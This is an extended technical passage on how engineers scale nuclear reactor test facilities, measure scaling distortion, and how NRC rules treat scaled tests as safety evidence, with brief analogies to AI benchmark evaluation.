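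In the first stage, engineers divide the plant into smaller and smaller parts. A reactor system contains a pressure vessel, the vessel contains a core, and the core contains water. The water may be liquid or vapour, and the liquid may form a pool, a film on the fuel rods or a cloud of droplets. Each form exchanges mass, momentum and energy with its surroundings through processes such as evaporation.

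In the second stage, engineers assign three measures to each process: the fraction of the volume the substance occupies, its surface area relative to its own volume, and the rate of exchange across that surface. Surface area matters because a litre of water evaporates much faster as fine droplets than as a pool.

In the third stage, the top-down analysis, engineers write a balance equation for each substance in each part of the plant. The equation states that the amount of mass, momentum or energy in a region changes only through what flows in and out and what the processes add or remove. They then divide every quantity by a typical value, which gives the equation this form:

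τ · d(V⁺ψ⁺)/dt = Δ(Q⁺ψ⁺) ± Σ Πₖ jₖ⁺Aₖ⁺

V is the volume of the region, ψ is the amount of mass, momentum or energy per unit of volume, and Q is the volume of fluid passing through per second. For process k, j is the rate of exchange per unit of surface and A is the surface area. The plus signs mark quantities after division by their typical values, so all of them are of roughly ordinary size, and the strength of each process shows up in the dimensionless group Π in front of it:

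Πₖ = τ · ωₖ, with τ = V/Q and ωₖ = jₖAₖ/(ψV)

The first factor, τ, is how long the fluid stays in the region. The second, ωₖ, is the fraction of the region's contents that the process would change per second, so 1/ωₖ is the time the process needs to make a substantial difference. Π is therefore the time available divided by the time needed. The larger Π is, the more the process can affect the result before the fluid leaves the region.

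To illustrate the ranking, suppose a tank holds 10 cubic metres of water and 0.1 cubic metres flows through each second, so the water stays for about 100 seconds. Warming all of it by 50 °C takes about 2.1 billion joules. A 21-megawatt heater supplies that much in 100 seconds, so its Π is 1. A 21-kilowatt heat leak through the side walls would take 100,000 seconds to remove the same amount, so its Π is 0.001.

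If an engineer copies the tank at full height with 1/64 of the volume, flow and heater power, the heater's Π is still 1. But the side walls have 1/8 of the original area around 1/64 of the water, so the Π of the heat leak rises to 0.008, eight times the correct value. The leak is still less than a hundredth as strong as the heater, so the engineer can reasonably ignore it. An eightfold error in the heater's Π would ruin the test.

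Engineers do this for every process, rank the groups by size, and design the facility so that the largest groups have the same values as in the plant. The ranking changes during an accident. Processes that dominate while water rushes out of a broken pipe may hardly matter while emergency water refills the core, so engineers divide the accident into phases and rank the groups separately for each. A facility built around the most important groups of one phase will usually be less accurate in the next.

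### When the two passes conflict

Top-down equations treat conditions as the same throughout a whole region. In the fourth stage, the bottom-up pass, engineers examine the highest-ranked processes inside those regions. For example, they study whether steam travels through a pipe as small bubbles or in large slugs. Sometimes they have no usable equation for such a process and turn to dimensional analysis. They list every quantity that could affect the process, such as speed, diameter and viscosity, and combine these into groups without units. This approach is relevant to comparisons with AI testing because it requires no governing equations, but it does require a complete list. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns that choosing the variables takes considerable experience, and that a missing one makes the groups inadequate.

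Even correctly chosen dimensionless groups may be impossible to match all at once. For a channel partly filled with water, the Froude number measures momentum relative to gravity, and the Reynolds number measures momentum relative to viscosity. In a quarter-size model with the same water, matching the Froude number requires half the plant's flow speed, while matching the Reynolds number requires four times the plant's speed. The designer can match only one, and chooses the one that has more effect on the process of interest.

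The two passes can also give conflicting results, as they do for the horizontal pipes that connect a reactor vessel to its steam generators. Steam and water flowing slowly through these pipes separate into layers, but faster flow raises waves that can fill the pipe. The transition depends on the Froude number, u²/(gD), where u is the flow speed and D is the pipe's diameter. If the top-down pass leads to power-to-volume scaling at 1/64, the test pipe has the same length and flow speed as the plant's pipe but 1/8 of its diameter, so the Froude number is eight times too high. The facility might therefore produce waves when the steam and water in the plant would stay in layers.

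To restore the Froude number with 1/64 of the flow, the designer needs a pipe with about 19% of the plant pipe's diameter instead of 12.5%. Keeping the volume at 1/64 then requires a pipe about 44% as long as the plant's. Water moves through it at 44% of the plant's speed, so it takes the same time to pass through. This is a good compromise because it changes the length and speed inside one pipe but preserves the timing, volume and layering. LSTF's designers used the Froude number this way to size their horizontal pipes. The wider, shorter pipe also reduces friction, which is otherwise too high in a narrow facility.

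When a conflict has no such neat solution, H2TS leaves the choice to the designer, who compares how strongly the competing processes act during the same part of the accident and accepts the smaller error. The method has still been practical enough for Oregon State University to use it in designing its APEX facility.

Once they have the main ratios, designers usually simulate an accident in both the plant and the planned facility with the same system code and compare the results. This can reveal a poor choice while it is still cheap to correct. Bhowmik, Sabharwall and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in Integral and Separate Effects Experiments for Water-Cooled Small Modular Reactors*, estimate that developing a facility and analysing its tests takes four to five years. They also point out that the final design has to use commercially available pipe diameters.

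This check is somewhat circular, since one purpose of the facility is to find out whether the code is right. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency sees a similar paradox in the scaling equations. Engineers derive dimensionless groups from equations for water and steam that they often cannot solve, and fill the gaps with formulas fitted to small, steady experiments, so the groups are only as reliable as those formulas. If steam and water flow in a different pattern at full size, matching the groups at small size will not reveal it.

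### Ranking phenomena before the test

Engineers usually begin with a Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT), which a panel of experts draws up for a particular plant and accident. Bhowmik and colleagues describe the steps in a 2023 paper. The panel states the problem, gathers existing knowledge, specifies the equipment, and divides the accident into phases. It chooses a figure of merit, such as the peak temperature of the cladding, and lists every plausible phenomenon. It then rates each phenomenon by how much it affects the figure of merit and how well engineers understand it, and records its reasons so that an informed reader can follow them.

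Engineers use the two ratings together to decide where to spend money. A very important phenomenon needs an experiment if it is poorly understood, but may not need one if it is already well understood.

A demonstration that the NRC organised in the 1980s applied the method to a large pipe break. The experts picked out five important phenomena:

- the rate at which coolant escapes through the break;
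- the heat stored in the fuel when the accident starts;
- how well the pumps work with a mixture of steam and water;
- steam pressure above the core, which holds back the water trying to refill it;
- emergency water that leaves through the break without reaching the core.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency later identified several omissions from the demonstration's uncertainty estimate, including heat radiation from fuel rods no longer covered by water and the swelling of hot cladding, which narrows the channels between the rods. Experts already knew about this kind of physics, so the omissions show that even a careful exercise can leave out a relevant process.

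Panels can make their ratings less arbitrary, but the ratings are still engineers' opinions. *Ranking Significant Phenomena in Physical Systems* (Dimenna and Larson, 1990) used the analytical hierarchy process, which combines many comparisons between pairs of items into a single ranking. People often find it easier to say which of two phenomena matters more than to place thirty of them in order. Another safeguard is a broad panel. *Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs) for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (Boyack, Motta and colleagues, 2001), which deals with fuel that has spent a long time in the reactor, has 23 named authors. For proposed gas-cooled reactors, a panel working for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission assessed importance and existing knowledge separately for normal operation and for several kinds of accident, including one in which air enters the reactor.

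The WMDP consortium's threat models resemble the first half of a PIRT, but the published set has no ratings of how much each stage contributes to an attack's success or how well that stage is understood. Readers therefore cannot tell whether purification has few questions because the consortium considered it less important or only because safe questions about it are hard to write.

Zuber later wanted to replace expert ranking with calculation. His newer method, fractional scaling analysis, ranks processes by how much each would change the quantity of interest. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's account of the method calls this ranking objective and describes it as superseding the "subjective" PIRT. The criticism is fair as far as ranking goes, because panels that disagree may have no way to settle the matter, while engineers who calculate different values can look for the number on which they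 differ. But a calculation ranks only the processes that somebody has put into the equation, and it needs typical values from measurements or from a trusted code. For a new design, these values may be missing. The agency itself still places a PIRT near the start of its recommended design sequence. This seems sensible, since a panel is a reasonable way to choose which processes to consider, even if calculation is a better way to rank them.

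### Fractional and dynamical scaling

Fractional scaling analysis starts from the rate at which a quantity F, such as the pressure in the vessel, changes in proportion to its own size:

ω = (1/F) · dF/dt

Multiplying ω by a characteristic time t gives the effect Ω = ωt, the fraction by which F changes. Zuber's criterion is that two processes are similar if they have the same Ω, even if one runs faster. A facility that loses 2% of its initial pressure per second for 25 seconds has undergone the same change as a plant that loses 1% per second for 50 seconds. The first quarter-size tank met this criterion. It drained in half the time, but at every corresponding moment it had lost the same fraction of its water as the full-size tank. Engineers can also use the method to bring together results from facilities of different sizes, and researchers have applied it to several reactor designs.

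When several processes act at once, each has its own ω, positive or negative, and their sum sets the characteristic time for the whole region. Engineers can then compare each process's share of the total change between the facility and the plant. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency finds the method less useful where engineers already know the dominant processes and can predict them well.

H2TS and fractional scaling both rely on values fixed at particular moments in an accident. José Reyes of Oregon State University introduced dynamical system scaling in 2015 to follow the whole course of events. An engineer using his method divides a conserved quantity, such as the energy in the vessel, by a reference value to get β, then plots β against its rate of change, ω, as the accident proceeds. This gives one curve for the plant and another for the test facility. If the processes are similar, the two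 curves coincide after a suitable change of scale. Where the curves separate, the engineer can see when the facility stops behaving like the plant and by how much.

Reyes describes five ways of changing the scale, and some older methods are special cases of these. Power-to-volume scaling, for example, leaves β and ω unchanged. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency called Reyes's approach promising in 2017, but it knew of only a few published applications and doubted that the simple geometry behind the formula for the gap between the curves would hold in a complex accident.

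## How scaling distortion arises and is measured

In a Semiscale experiment in the 1970s, hot walls delayed emergency water from reaching the bottom of the reactor vessel by about 10 seconds. In LOFT, a wider facility also in Idaho, the same effect caused a delay of only 0.5 to 1 second. Both facilities modeled the same kind of plant and used power-to-volume scaling, so an engineer with results from only one could have badly misjudged the delay in the plant.

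### Hot walls and narrow vessels

When a main pipe breaks, the vessel's steel is still at operating temperature. Emergency water runs into the downcomer, touches the steel and boils. The steam rises against the water still coming down. The more steel there is per litre of water, the more steam forms and the longer the water takes to get through.

A pipe of diameter D and length L has a wall area of πDL and holds a volume of πD²L/4, so its wall area per unit volume of fluid is 4/D. If a facility keeps the plant's full height but only a fraction Vᵣ of its volume, its diameter is √Vᵣ times the plant's. Its wall area per unit volume of fluid is then 1/√Vᵣ times the plant's, which is ten times too large at 1/100 of the volume.

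The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives length-to-diameter ratios of 24.1 for Semiscale, 4.53 for LOFT and about 3 for a typical plant. Semiscale and LOFT were the same length, so Semiscale had less than a fifth of LOFT's diameter and about 5.3 times as much wall area per litre. But its delay was 10 to 20 times as long. One possible reason is that the effect reinforces itself, since water held up by steam stays against the hot steel and makes more steam. Another is that Semiscale was too narrow for a ring-shaped downcomer, so its designers used a separate pipe outside the vessel, which also affected the flow.

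LOFT's proportions were close to the plant's, but matching proportions does not preserve the ratio of wall area to volume. An exact quarter-size copy has four times as much wall area per litre as the original, because the ratio rises as the diameter shrinks. Still, engineers did not consider LOFT's delay significant, which seems fair for an error of a second or less.

The Idaho laboratory's *ECC delivery and distribution in scaled PWR experiments* used Semiscale and LOFT to look for a trend. It related the two facilities to commercial plants by volume, and argued that engineers could use this relation to bound what would happen in a plant. For the hot-wall delay the trend is reassuring, because the wider facility had the shorter delay and the plant is wider still. The argument assumes that no new effects appear between LOFT's size and the plant's.

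Not every unwelcome result is due to scaling distortion. In the 1980s, experimenters at LOBI, a European Commission facility in Italy, pumped cold water into an empty steam generator, the component in which the reactor's water gives up its heat. The water entered about 10 metres above the bottom, and much of it boiled on the hot outer walls. The steam kept the rest from reaching the bottom for a few minutes, although a system code had predicted that water would collect there almost at once. Meanwhile, the heated rods that stood in for fuel reached their temperature limit and the power shut off automatically.

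LOBI's narrow passages may have exaggerated the delay, but nobody knows by how much. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency was concerned because some plants' accident procedures already relied on this kind of injection, and nobody had shown comprehensively that the codes could simulate it. Without a test using passages of the right width, engineers could not tell whether the code's predictions for the plant were too optimistic or the facility's results were too pessimistic.

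Some distortions arise because a test facility has too few parts. A plant's steam generator contains more than 4,000 tubes of different heights. When water circulates slowly without pumps, it can flow backwards through some of them, which makes it harder for water to circulate through the rest of the circuit. A facility with only a few tubes cannot reproduce this mix of forward and backward flow, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency puts the minimum at about ten tubes per steam generator.

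Removing one distortion can also create another. At PUMA, the quarter-height facility at Purdue, designers made one section narrow so that steam would rise in the right pattern. The steam then moved through the water at the same relative speed as in the plant, but the flow around the whole circuit was half as fast, so the mixture contained the wrong proportion of steam. The scaling equations also leave out differences that analysts do not know, such as the sharpness of pipe edges and small leaks through valves, and some of these can determine how an accident develops.

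### Emergency water that bypasses the core

Semiscale tests near the end of the 1960s had revealed a more alarming problem. In a simulated pipe break, almost all the emergency water that entered while the pressure was falling flowed straight out through the break. Engineers called this bypass, and it cast doubt on whether emergency cooling would work at all in a large accident.

The NRC paid for tests at two American laboratories, Battelle Columbus and Creare, in model vessels at 1/30, 1/15, 2/15 and 1/5 of the plant's length. Experimenters sent steam up the downcomer and water down it, and measured how much water got through. With enough steam, none did. To apply this to a plant, they needed to know how the steam speed that stops all the water depends on size. Two formulas were available:

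j* = u · √(ρₛ / (gD(ρ_w − ρₛ)))

K = u · √ρₛ / (gσ(ρ_w − ρₛ))^(1/4)

Here u is the upward speed of the steam, averaged over the whole passage. ρₛ and ρ_w are the densities of steam and water, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and σ is the surface tension of water. D is the width of the passage, or the circumference for a downcomer. If the water stops at a fixed value of j*, known as the Wallis number, the steam speed needed to stop it rises with the square root of D. If it stops at a fixed value of K, the Kutateladze number, the speed is the same at every size, because K does not include D.

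The choice of formula depends on what limits the waves that steam raises on the water. The walls limit them in a small passage, while surface tension limits them in a larger one, where the critical wavelength is about 2.4 millimetres at four times atmospheric pressure. If engineers fit both formulas to the same 1/15-scale result, the small-passage formula gives a critical steam speed in the plant √15, or about 3.9, times as high as the large-passage formula does.

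In *Progress on ECC Bypass Scaling*, Rothe, Crowley and Block (1978) fitted nearly all the small-scale data with one rule, in which complete bypass of water at its boiling point begins at a dimensionless steam speed of about 0.4. They added that methods of extrapolating to full scale "remain equivocal". Even consistent data from small vessels could not distinguish between rules that differ only at larger sizes. The WMDP check by Li and colleagues has a similar limitation, because results on the public and held-back questions agreed but both sets used the same four-choice format.

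By the mid-1970s, researchers had reason to think that sideways flow inside the vessel could be very important, but the largest facilities of the time, including LOFT, were two or three orders of magnitude too small to settle the question. According to *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program* (Damerell and Simons, 1993), a single full-size facility for all the tests would have been too expensive and technically impractical. Germany, Japan and the United States therefore divided the work, at a total cost of about $500 million. Germany built the Upper Plenum Test Facility (UPTF) at full size, Japan built two smaller facilities to study the core, and the United States supplied instruments and tested its system code against the results.

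UPTF was still a stand-in because it had no fuel, and nozzles injected steam and water where the core would have been. But its downcomer was as large as a plant's, which was necessary to answer the bypass question.

In one full-size test, 320 kilograms of steam per second rose through the vessel while water 115 °C below its boiling point entered through three of the four cold legs, the pipes that normally return coolant to the vessel. The fourth was broken. Most of the water from the inlet nearest the break flowed straight out of the vessel, while water from the two inlets on the far side fell to the bottom with little interference from the steam. Glaeser and Rohatgi (2019), in *Scaling Ability of the Counter-Current Flow Limitation (CCFL) Correlations*, report that nobody had observed such uneven flow in the small tests, and that formulas fitted to those tests underpredict how much water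 reaches the bottom at full size.

They also compare UPTF directly with the 1/5-scale vessel and find that much more water reached the bottom at UPTF. This comparison is imperfect because the water was at its boiling point in the smaller vessel but slightly below it at UPTF. Cooler water condenses some of the steam, which weakens the upward flow. But a small temperature difference would not explain why water from one inlet fell and water from another escaped.

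The small tests therefore erred on the safe side, at least about bypass. They underpredicted how much emergency water would reach the bottom of the vessel, compared with UPTF, so engineers who relied on them would have expected a hotter core than the plant would have had. Damerell and Simons report that water fills the bottom before the pressure has finished falling, which eliminates a potential 100 °C rise in core temperature.

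The small bypass tests happened to be conservative, but small facilities do not always err in that direction. Early rewetting in LOFT made the cladding cooler than it would probably have been in a plant. Electric heaters without the gas gap of real fuel rods cause the opposite error because they stay hot for longer. Before UPTF ran, engineers could have called the small bypass tests conservative only by assuming that the flow would be no less favourable at full size.

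The system codes' errors also depended on vessel size. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency describes a comparison of TRAC-PF1, a version of the American code, with bypass tests from 1/30 scale up to UPTF. The code overpredicted how fast the bottom of the smaller vessels would fill with water, but underpredicted it for UPTF. An engineer who had only the small tests might have corrected the code to let less water through, which would have made the error worse at full size.

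The sign of the error also depended on factors other than size. *Comparison of TRAC-PD2 calculations to emergency-core-coolant bypass data* tested an earlier version of the code against data from Battelle's 2/15-scale vessel. That version generally underpredicted the steam flow needed to keep water out, and so tended to overpredict bypass, although the error was insignificant when the water was close to boiling. A code's error in one small facility is therefore a poor basis for correcting its full-size predictions, even if the error is small and repeatable.

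### The H2TS measure of distortion

The stories of Semiscale and bypass show which way an error went, but a designer also wants a number, preferably before building anything. Zuber and his colleagues proposed one as part of H2TS, which assigns each process a dimensionless group Π, the time available for the process divided by the time it needs. Their measure of distortion is the relative difference between the two values of the group:

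distortion = (Π_plant − Π_facility) / Π_plant

If a process has Π = 0.5 in the plant and 0.4 in the facility, the distortion is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The process is a fifth weaker in the facility than it should be. A negative value means the process is too strong.

This percentage can be misleading, as the heated tank from the discussion of H2TS shows. The tank's heater had Π = 1 and its heat leak had Π = 0.001. In the narrow copy, the leak's Π rose to 0.008, so its distortion is (0.001 − 0.008)/0.001 = −700%. Suppose the copy's heater is also slightly too weak, with Π = 0.9 and a distortion of 10%. The heater then warms the water by 45 °C instead of 50 °C, an error of 5 °C. The leak cools the water by 0.4 °C instead of 0.05 °C, an error of 0.35 °C. The leak therefore causes less than a tenth of the heater's error, although its distortion is 70 times as large.

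The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also finds it hard to compare processes or judge a design from distortion values that can range widely, for example from −200% to +200%. The scale is lopsided too, since a process at half its proper strength has a distortion of +50%, but one at twice its proper strength has −100%. A value above +100% means that the process runs in the opposite direction in the facility, for example because a wall that should heat the water cools it instead.

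H2TS partly avoids this problem, because engineers rank the processes first and can then ignore the leak. Fractional scaling analysis goes further by subtracting one fractional change from the other without dividing by the plant's value. In the tank example, this gives −0.007 for the leak and 0.1 for the heater, which ranks them correctly.

But neither method gives the number of degrees that a distortion adds to the peak cladding temperature. That calculation is easy for the tank because the effects of the heater and the leak add up. In a reactor accident, heat makes steam, steam holds back water, and less water makes the core hotter. To find the effect of one distortion, engineers have to follow it through the whole accident, usually with a system code whose accuracy at full size is itself in question.

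There is also no agreed limit on acceptable distortion. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls the matter controversial and says that the limit depends on how engineers will use the test. They can accept more distortion when checking a code than when estimating its uncertainty. *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics applications* (Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues, 2023) still lists the missing limit and the missing link between distortion and the figure of merit as open problems. The paper condenses the agency's work, so it is not independent confirmation, but it suggests that the specialists had not settled either problem by 2023.

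### Distortions that carry over

A large pipe break has three main phases. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives typical durations of about 30 seconds for blowdown, when water rushes out and the pressure falls, 10 seconds for refill, when emergency water fills the bottom of the vessel, and 250 seconds for reflood, when the water rises through the core. H2TS compares the plant and the facility separately in each phase, so it misses any error that starts in one phase and affects the next.

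Semiscale's hot-wall delay in the downcomer is such an error. The delay is about ten seconds, as long as the whole refill phase, so it would roughly double the time before water reaches the core. If the 100 °C rise that Damerell and Simons associate with refill takes about 10 seconds, the delay would heat the fuel by another 100 °C, though this is only a rough estimate.

Reflood then starts with rods that are too hot. Above a certain temperature, a layer of steam separates the cladding from the water and slows the cooling, so a hotter start can leave more of the core poorly cooled. Even if every process during reflood had the right strength, the facility would still reach the wrong peak temperature because it started too hot.

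Semiscale also distorted reflood because its nearly one-dimensional flow misrepresented how droplets settle out above the core. This settling affects how many droplets reach the steam generators, where they boil and raise the pressure that the incoming water has to overcome. Both the late start and the wrong flow above the core affect the final cladding temperature. Some errors may cancel, so a facility can give the right temperature despite its distortions, but the same errors might not cancel in a different accident.

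The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency therefore calls for a measure that adds up distortion over time. Mascari and colleagues mention the alternative of dividing one long test into several and adjusting the starting conditions of each. Experimenters could then begin reflood with rods at the plant's expected temperature, whatever happened in the facility during refill. This seems a sensible way to keep an error in one phase from affecting the next. However, for a plant that has never had the accident, the right starting temperature will probably have to come from a system code.

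### When the larger plant behaves differently

UPTF's results were so different because water and steam met in a different way at full size. Glaeser and Rohatgi describe three arrangements, and their formulas imply a different effect of size in each:

| Downcomer | How water and steam meet | Steam speed that stops all the water |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Water bridges the gap and breaks into globules | Rises with the square root of size |
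| Wider | Water runs down as a film with waves on it | Stays the same at any size |
| As large as a plant's | Water falls below its inlets while steam flows to the break | Rises in proportion to size |

As vessels get wider, the critical speed rises, levels off, and then rises again at plant size. An engineer with data only from the smaller vessels could reasonably expect it to stay level. Glaeser and Rohatgi conclude that engineers cannot extrapolate to reactor size from vessels with less than one-ninth of the plant's circumference, which excludes the 1/30- and 1/15-scale vessels. The 1/5-scale vessel is above that threshold, but its results still did not match UPTF's.

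The formula that fits UPTF contains a quantity missing from the earlier ones, a length that depends on where the water enters:

L = ½πd · sin²(θ/2)

Here d is the outer diameter of the downcomer and θ is the angle between the inlet and the broken pipe. The value of sin²(θ/2) is 1 for an inlet directly opposite the break and about 0.15 for one an eighth of the way round from it. The steam speed needed to stop all the water is proportional to L, so steam can stop water from the near inlet at about a seventh of the speed needed for the far one. The earlier formulas assumed that the downcomer behaved the same way around its whole circumference, which is badly wrong for a large vessel. Dimensional analysis could not have corrected this error without the missing length.

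The distortion formula would not have revealed the change either, because it compares the strength of the same process in two places. Engineers could have matched every group for a wavy film of water in the 1/5-scale vessel and calculated a distortion of zero, even though most of the water in a plant does not meet the steam as a wavy film. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concludes that scaling analysis works only while the underlying physics stays the same, and that neither extrapolation nor scaling can predict a flow regime that first appears at a larger size.

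When the physics stays the same, a rule from a small test can hold up very well at larger sizes. In some small-break accidents, steam flows from the core to the steam generators through a mostly horizontal pipe called the hot leg, condenses, and runs back as water along the bottom of the same pipe. Gravity acts across this flow instead of along it, so surface tension does not set the size of the waves, and the pipe's diameter is the length that matters at every size. Glaeser and Rohatgi find that the Wallis formula applies to hot legs of all sizes, from small pipes to the 750-millimetre pipes in a plant. They can be confident of this because UPTF also had a full-size hot leg.

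## What regulators require before a scaled test counts as evidence

An engineer who measures a peak cladding temperature of 700 °C in a test facility uses it to check a system code, not as the plant's temperature. The engineer simulates the test with the code, compares the calculation with the measurement, and repeats this for many other tests. If the code matches the measurements well enough, the engineer uses it to simulate the accident in the full-size plant and adds an allowance for its errors. The regulator compares that result with the temperature limit.

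This indirect route makes some distortions tolerable. A facility can have far too much hot steel for its volume and still provide a useful test, because the engineer models the same steel in the code. A code that correctly predicts the extra steam may well predict the smaller amount in the plant too, but only if its formulas hold at full size. Frepoli (2020), in *Scaling Analysis of Thermal-Hydraulic Integral Systems*, points out that nearly all integral facilities are smaller than the plants they represent, and that analysts must show how the two are similar before extending a code's success from the facility to the plant. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns that even a code that works at every tested size may not apply to everything that happens in a plant.

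In the United States, NRC reviewers check that an operator's analysis of a loss-of-coolant accident allows for the code's errors in one of two ways. The operator can make the result demonstrably conservative by following Appendix K, which requires pessimistic assumptions. For example, the operator must assume that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than a 1971 industry standard predicts. Since 1988, operators have also been able to use a realistic calculation and estimate its uncertainty. If a code calculates a peak cladding temperature of 900 °C and the operator can show that the true value is very unlikely to be more than 200 °C higher, the operator compares 1,100 °C with the limit of about 1,200 °C.

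### The rules for new safety features

An applicant with an unusual design also has to show that enough evidence exists about its safety features. The rule is section 50.43(e) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part of the NRC's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*. It covers designs that differ significantly from water-cooled reactors licensed before 1997, and designs that rely on simplified or passive means of staying safe, such as a tank that drains by gravity instead of a pump. The applicant can satisfy it by meeting three conditions:

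- analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination of these demonstrates how each safety feature performs;
- the same kinds of evidence show that the effects of the features on one another are acceptable;
- enough data exist to assess the analytical tools over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents.

The first condition alone would let an applicant rely entirely on calculation, but the third requires data to check the calculation code. The rule does not define how much data is enough, and it does not mention scaling or distortion.

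Alternatively, the applicant can test a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. The NRC defines a prototype plant as one similar to the proposed design "in all features and size", though it may have extra equipment to protect staff and the public during testing. This avoids scaling distortion, but it requires building a complete reactor and putting it through accidents. That may be realistic for a very small reactor, but the difficulty of doing it with a large one is why engineers built scaled test facilities.

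Part 53 is a newer set of licensing rules that took effect on 29 April 2026. Applicants can choose whether to use it, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* (2026). Its equivalent provision, section 53.440(a)(1) in the NRC's *Design requirements*, allows analysis, test programmes, prototype testing, operating experience or a combination. It requires applicants to consider how features interact across the plant and what conditions those features will face during the plant's lifetime. It omits the sentence about having enough data to assess the analytical tools, but another section of Part 53 requires applicants to qualify their codes for the range of conditions in which they use them. That would be hard without test data, so the practical difference is probably small.

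Later in 2026 the NRC finalised another option under both sets of rules, which lets applicants draw on a demonstration reactor that the Department of Energy or the Defense Department has authorised and tested. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must identify how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration reactor, including in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Supporting guidance took effect on 23 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

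FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports objections that military data might be classified and that the departments accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and that its safety standards had not changed. A demonstration reactor is good evidence for a commercial copy of the same size. If the commercial version is five times as powerful, the applicant has a scaling problem again, and a list of differences between the two reactors will not show how much each one matters.

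### Scaling in Regulatory Guide 1.203

The NRC's detailed advice on scaling is in Regulatory Guide 1.203, issued in 2005. The guide describes how to develop an evaluation model, which is the code together with the inputs, assumptions and procedures engineers use with it. The NRC does not require applicants to follow its regulatory guides and accepts other methods that give it an adequate basis for a decision.

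The guide has 20 steps. In steps 1 to 4, engineers specify the accident, choose the figure of merit and rank the phenomena. In steps 5 to 9, they assemble the test data. They build the evaluation model in steps 10 to 12 and check it in steps 13 to 20. Five of the steps deal directly with scale:

| Step | What the engineers do |
|---|---|
| 6 | Carry out a scaling analysis and work out which ratios the tests must preserve |
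| 8 | Evaluate the effects of distortions in integral tests, and whether separate-effect results apply at full size |
| 15 | Check whether each formula in the code remains valid at the plant's size |
| 19 | Look for unexplained differences between facilities, or between calculation and measurement, that might come from scale |
| 20 | Estimate the remaining errors and uncertainties in the plant calculation |

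Engineers can return from step 8 to step 7, in which they collect existing data or run new tests. If a distortion has an important effect on the purpose of the test, they may need another facility. The guide sets no percentage above which a distortion is unacceptable, so the applicant has to argue each case and the NRC has to judge it. Bhowmik and colleagues likewise write that an integral facility "is not a simulator". It does not have to reproduce the whole accident, but distortions in the highest-ranked phenomena have to be acceptable.

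Steps 15 and 19 deal with different errors. A formula for the flow of steam past water might be correct at every size, while the whole code is less accurate for large facilities because two small errors no longer cancel. A code can also predict a whole test correctly by combining two wrong formulas. An applicant therefore needs both separate-effect and integral tests.

### CSAU and UMAE

Much of the guide comes from Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU), an earlier method that the NRC and its contractors developed in the 1980s to support the change that allowed realistic calculations. CSAU's first demonstration was the large-break exercise in which experts picked out five important phenomena.

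CSAU has 14 steps. Engineers choose an accident and a plant, rank the phenomena, and fix one version of the code so that nobody can adjust it to improve the answer. They then compare the code's predictions with test results to find a plausible range for each important quantity, such as the rate at which water escapes through the break. Finally, they vary these quantities within their ranges, recalculate the accident, and combine the results into an overall uncertainty in the peak cladding temperature.

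To account for scale, one step has engineers compare the code's errors across facilities of different sizes. If the errors change with size, they add a correction or a larger uncertainty to the plant calculation. This is useful because it gives an estimate of the effect of scale in degrees. However, the engineers can vary only the quantities on their list, so the final uncertainty would not have included effects omitted from the first demonstration, such as the swelling of hot cladding.

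The Uncertainty Methodology based on Accuracy Extrapolation (UMAE) was developed at the University of Pisa. Engineers using it compare the code's final predictions with measurements from integral tests and extrapolate the observed errors to the plant, rather than estimating an uncertainty for each process.

Suppose the fuel in four facilities starts to heat up at 0.95, 0.98, 1.02 and 1.05 times the calculated time, with no trend with facility size. If the code calculates 400 seconds for the plant, the engineer might expect heating to start between about 380 and 420 seconds. This example simplifies the full method, which treats the errors statistically. If the ratio instead rose steadily with facility size, the engineer could not use the same range for the plant.

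Before extrapolating from scaled tests to a plant, engineers have to show that the computer code predicts each test well, that the same phenomena occur in the tests and the plant, and that the code's errors do not depend on scale. To check that the phenomena match, they can run the plant model from the starting conditions of a small test, with power and flows multiplied by the ratio of the plant's volume to the test facility's. If the calculated accident differs from the test, they have to find out why.

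UMAE includes errors from processes that nobody listed, as long as those processes occurred in the tests. Its weakness is the condition about scale. LOBI, the Italian facility, had about 1/712 of a plant's volume, and Japan's LSTF had 1/48. The volume increases about 15-fold from LOBI to LSTF and another 48-fold from LSTF to the plant, so finding no trend between the two facilities gives an engineer little evidence about the plant. In the bypass tests, the code's error changed direction between the small vessels and full-size UPTF.

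The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concludes from tests at different scales that the accuracy of system codes may not depend on scale. This conclusion is tentative, and it is not an independent endorsement of UMAE, because the report's editor, Francesco D'Auria, led that method's development. His experience does make him well placed to judge. The conclusion seems most reasonable for processes that have also been tested at full size.

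### What agreement between facilities proves

Engineers look for effects of scale by running counterpart tests, in which they simulate the same accident in facilities of different size or design, with starting conditions and power scaled to match. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists several such programmes, including LOFT with Semiscale and LOFT with LOBI. A larger one included LOBI, SPES in Italy, BETHSY in France, LSTF in Japan and PSB in Russia.

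The value of agreement depends on what the facilities have in common. If t is the true value in the plant, c an error common to both facilities, and s₁ and s₂ errors specific to each one, their measurements are:

m₁ = t + c + s₁ and m₂ = t + c + s₂

The difference between them is s₁ − s₂. The common error c drops out, so two facilities can agree exactly and both be wrong.

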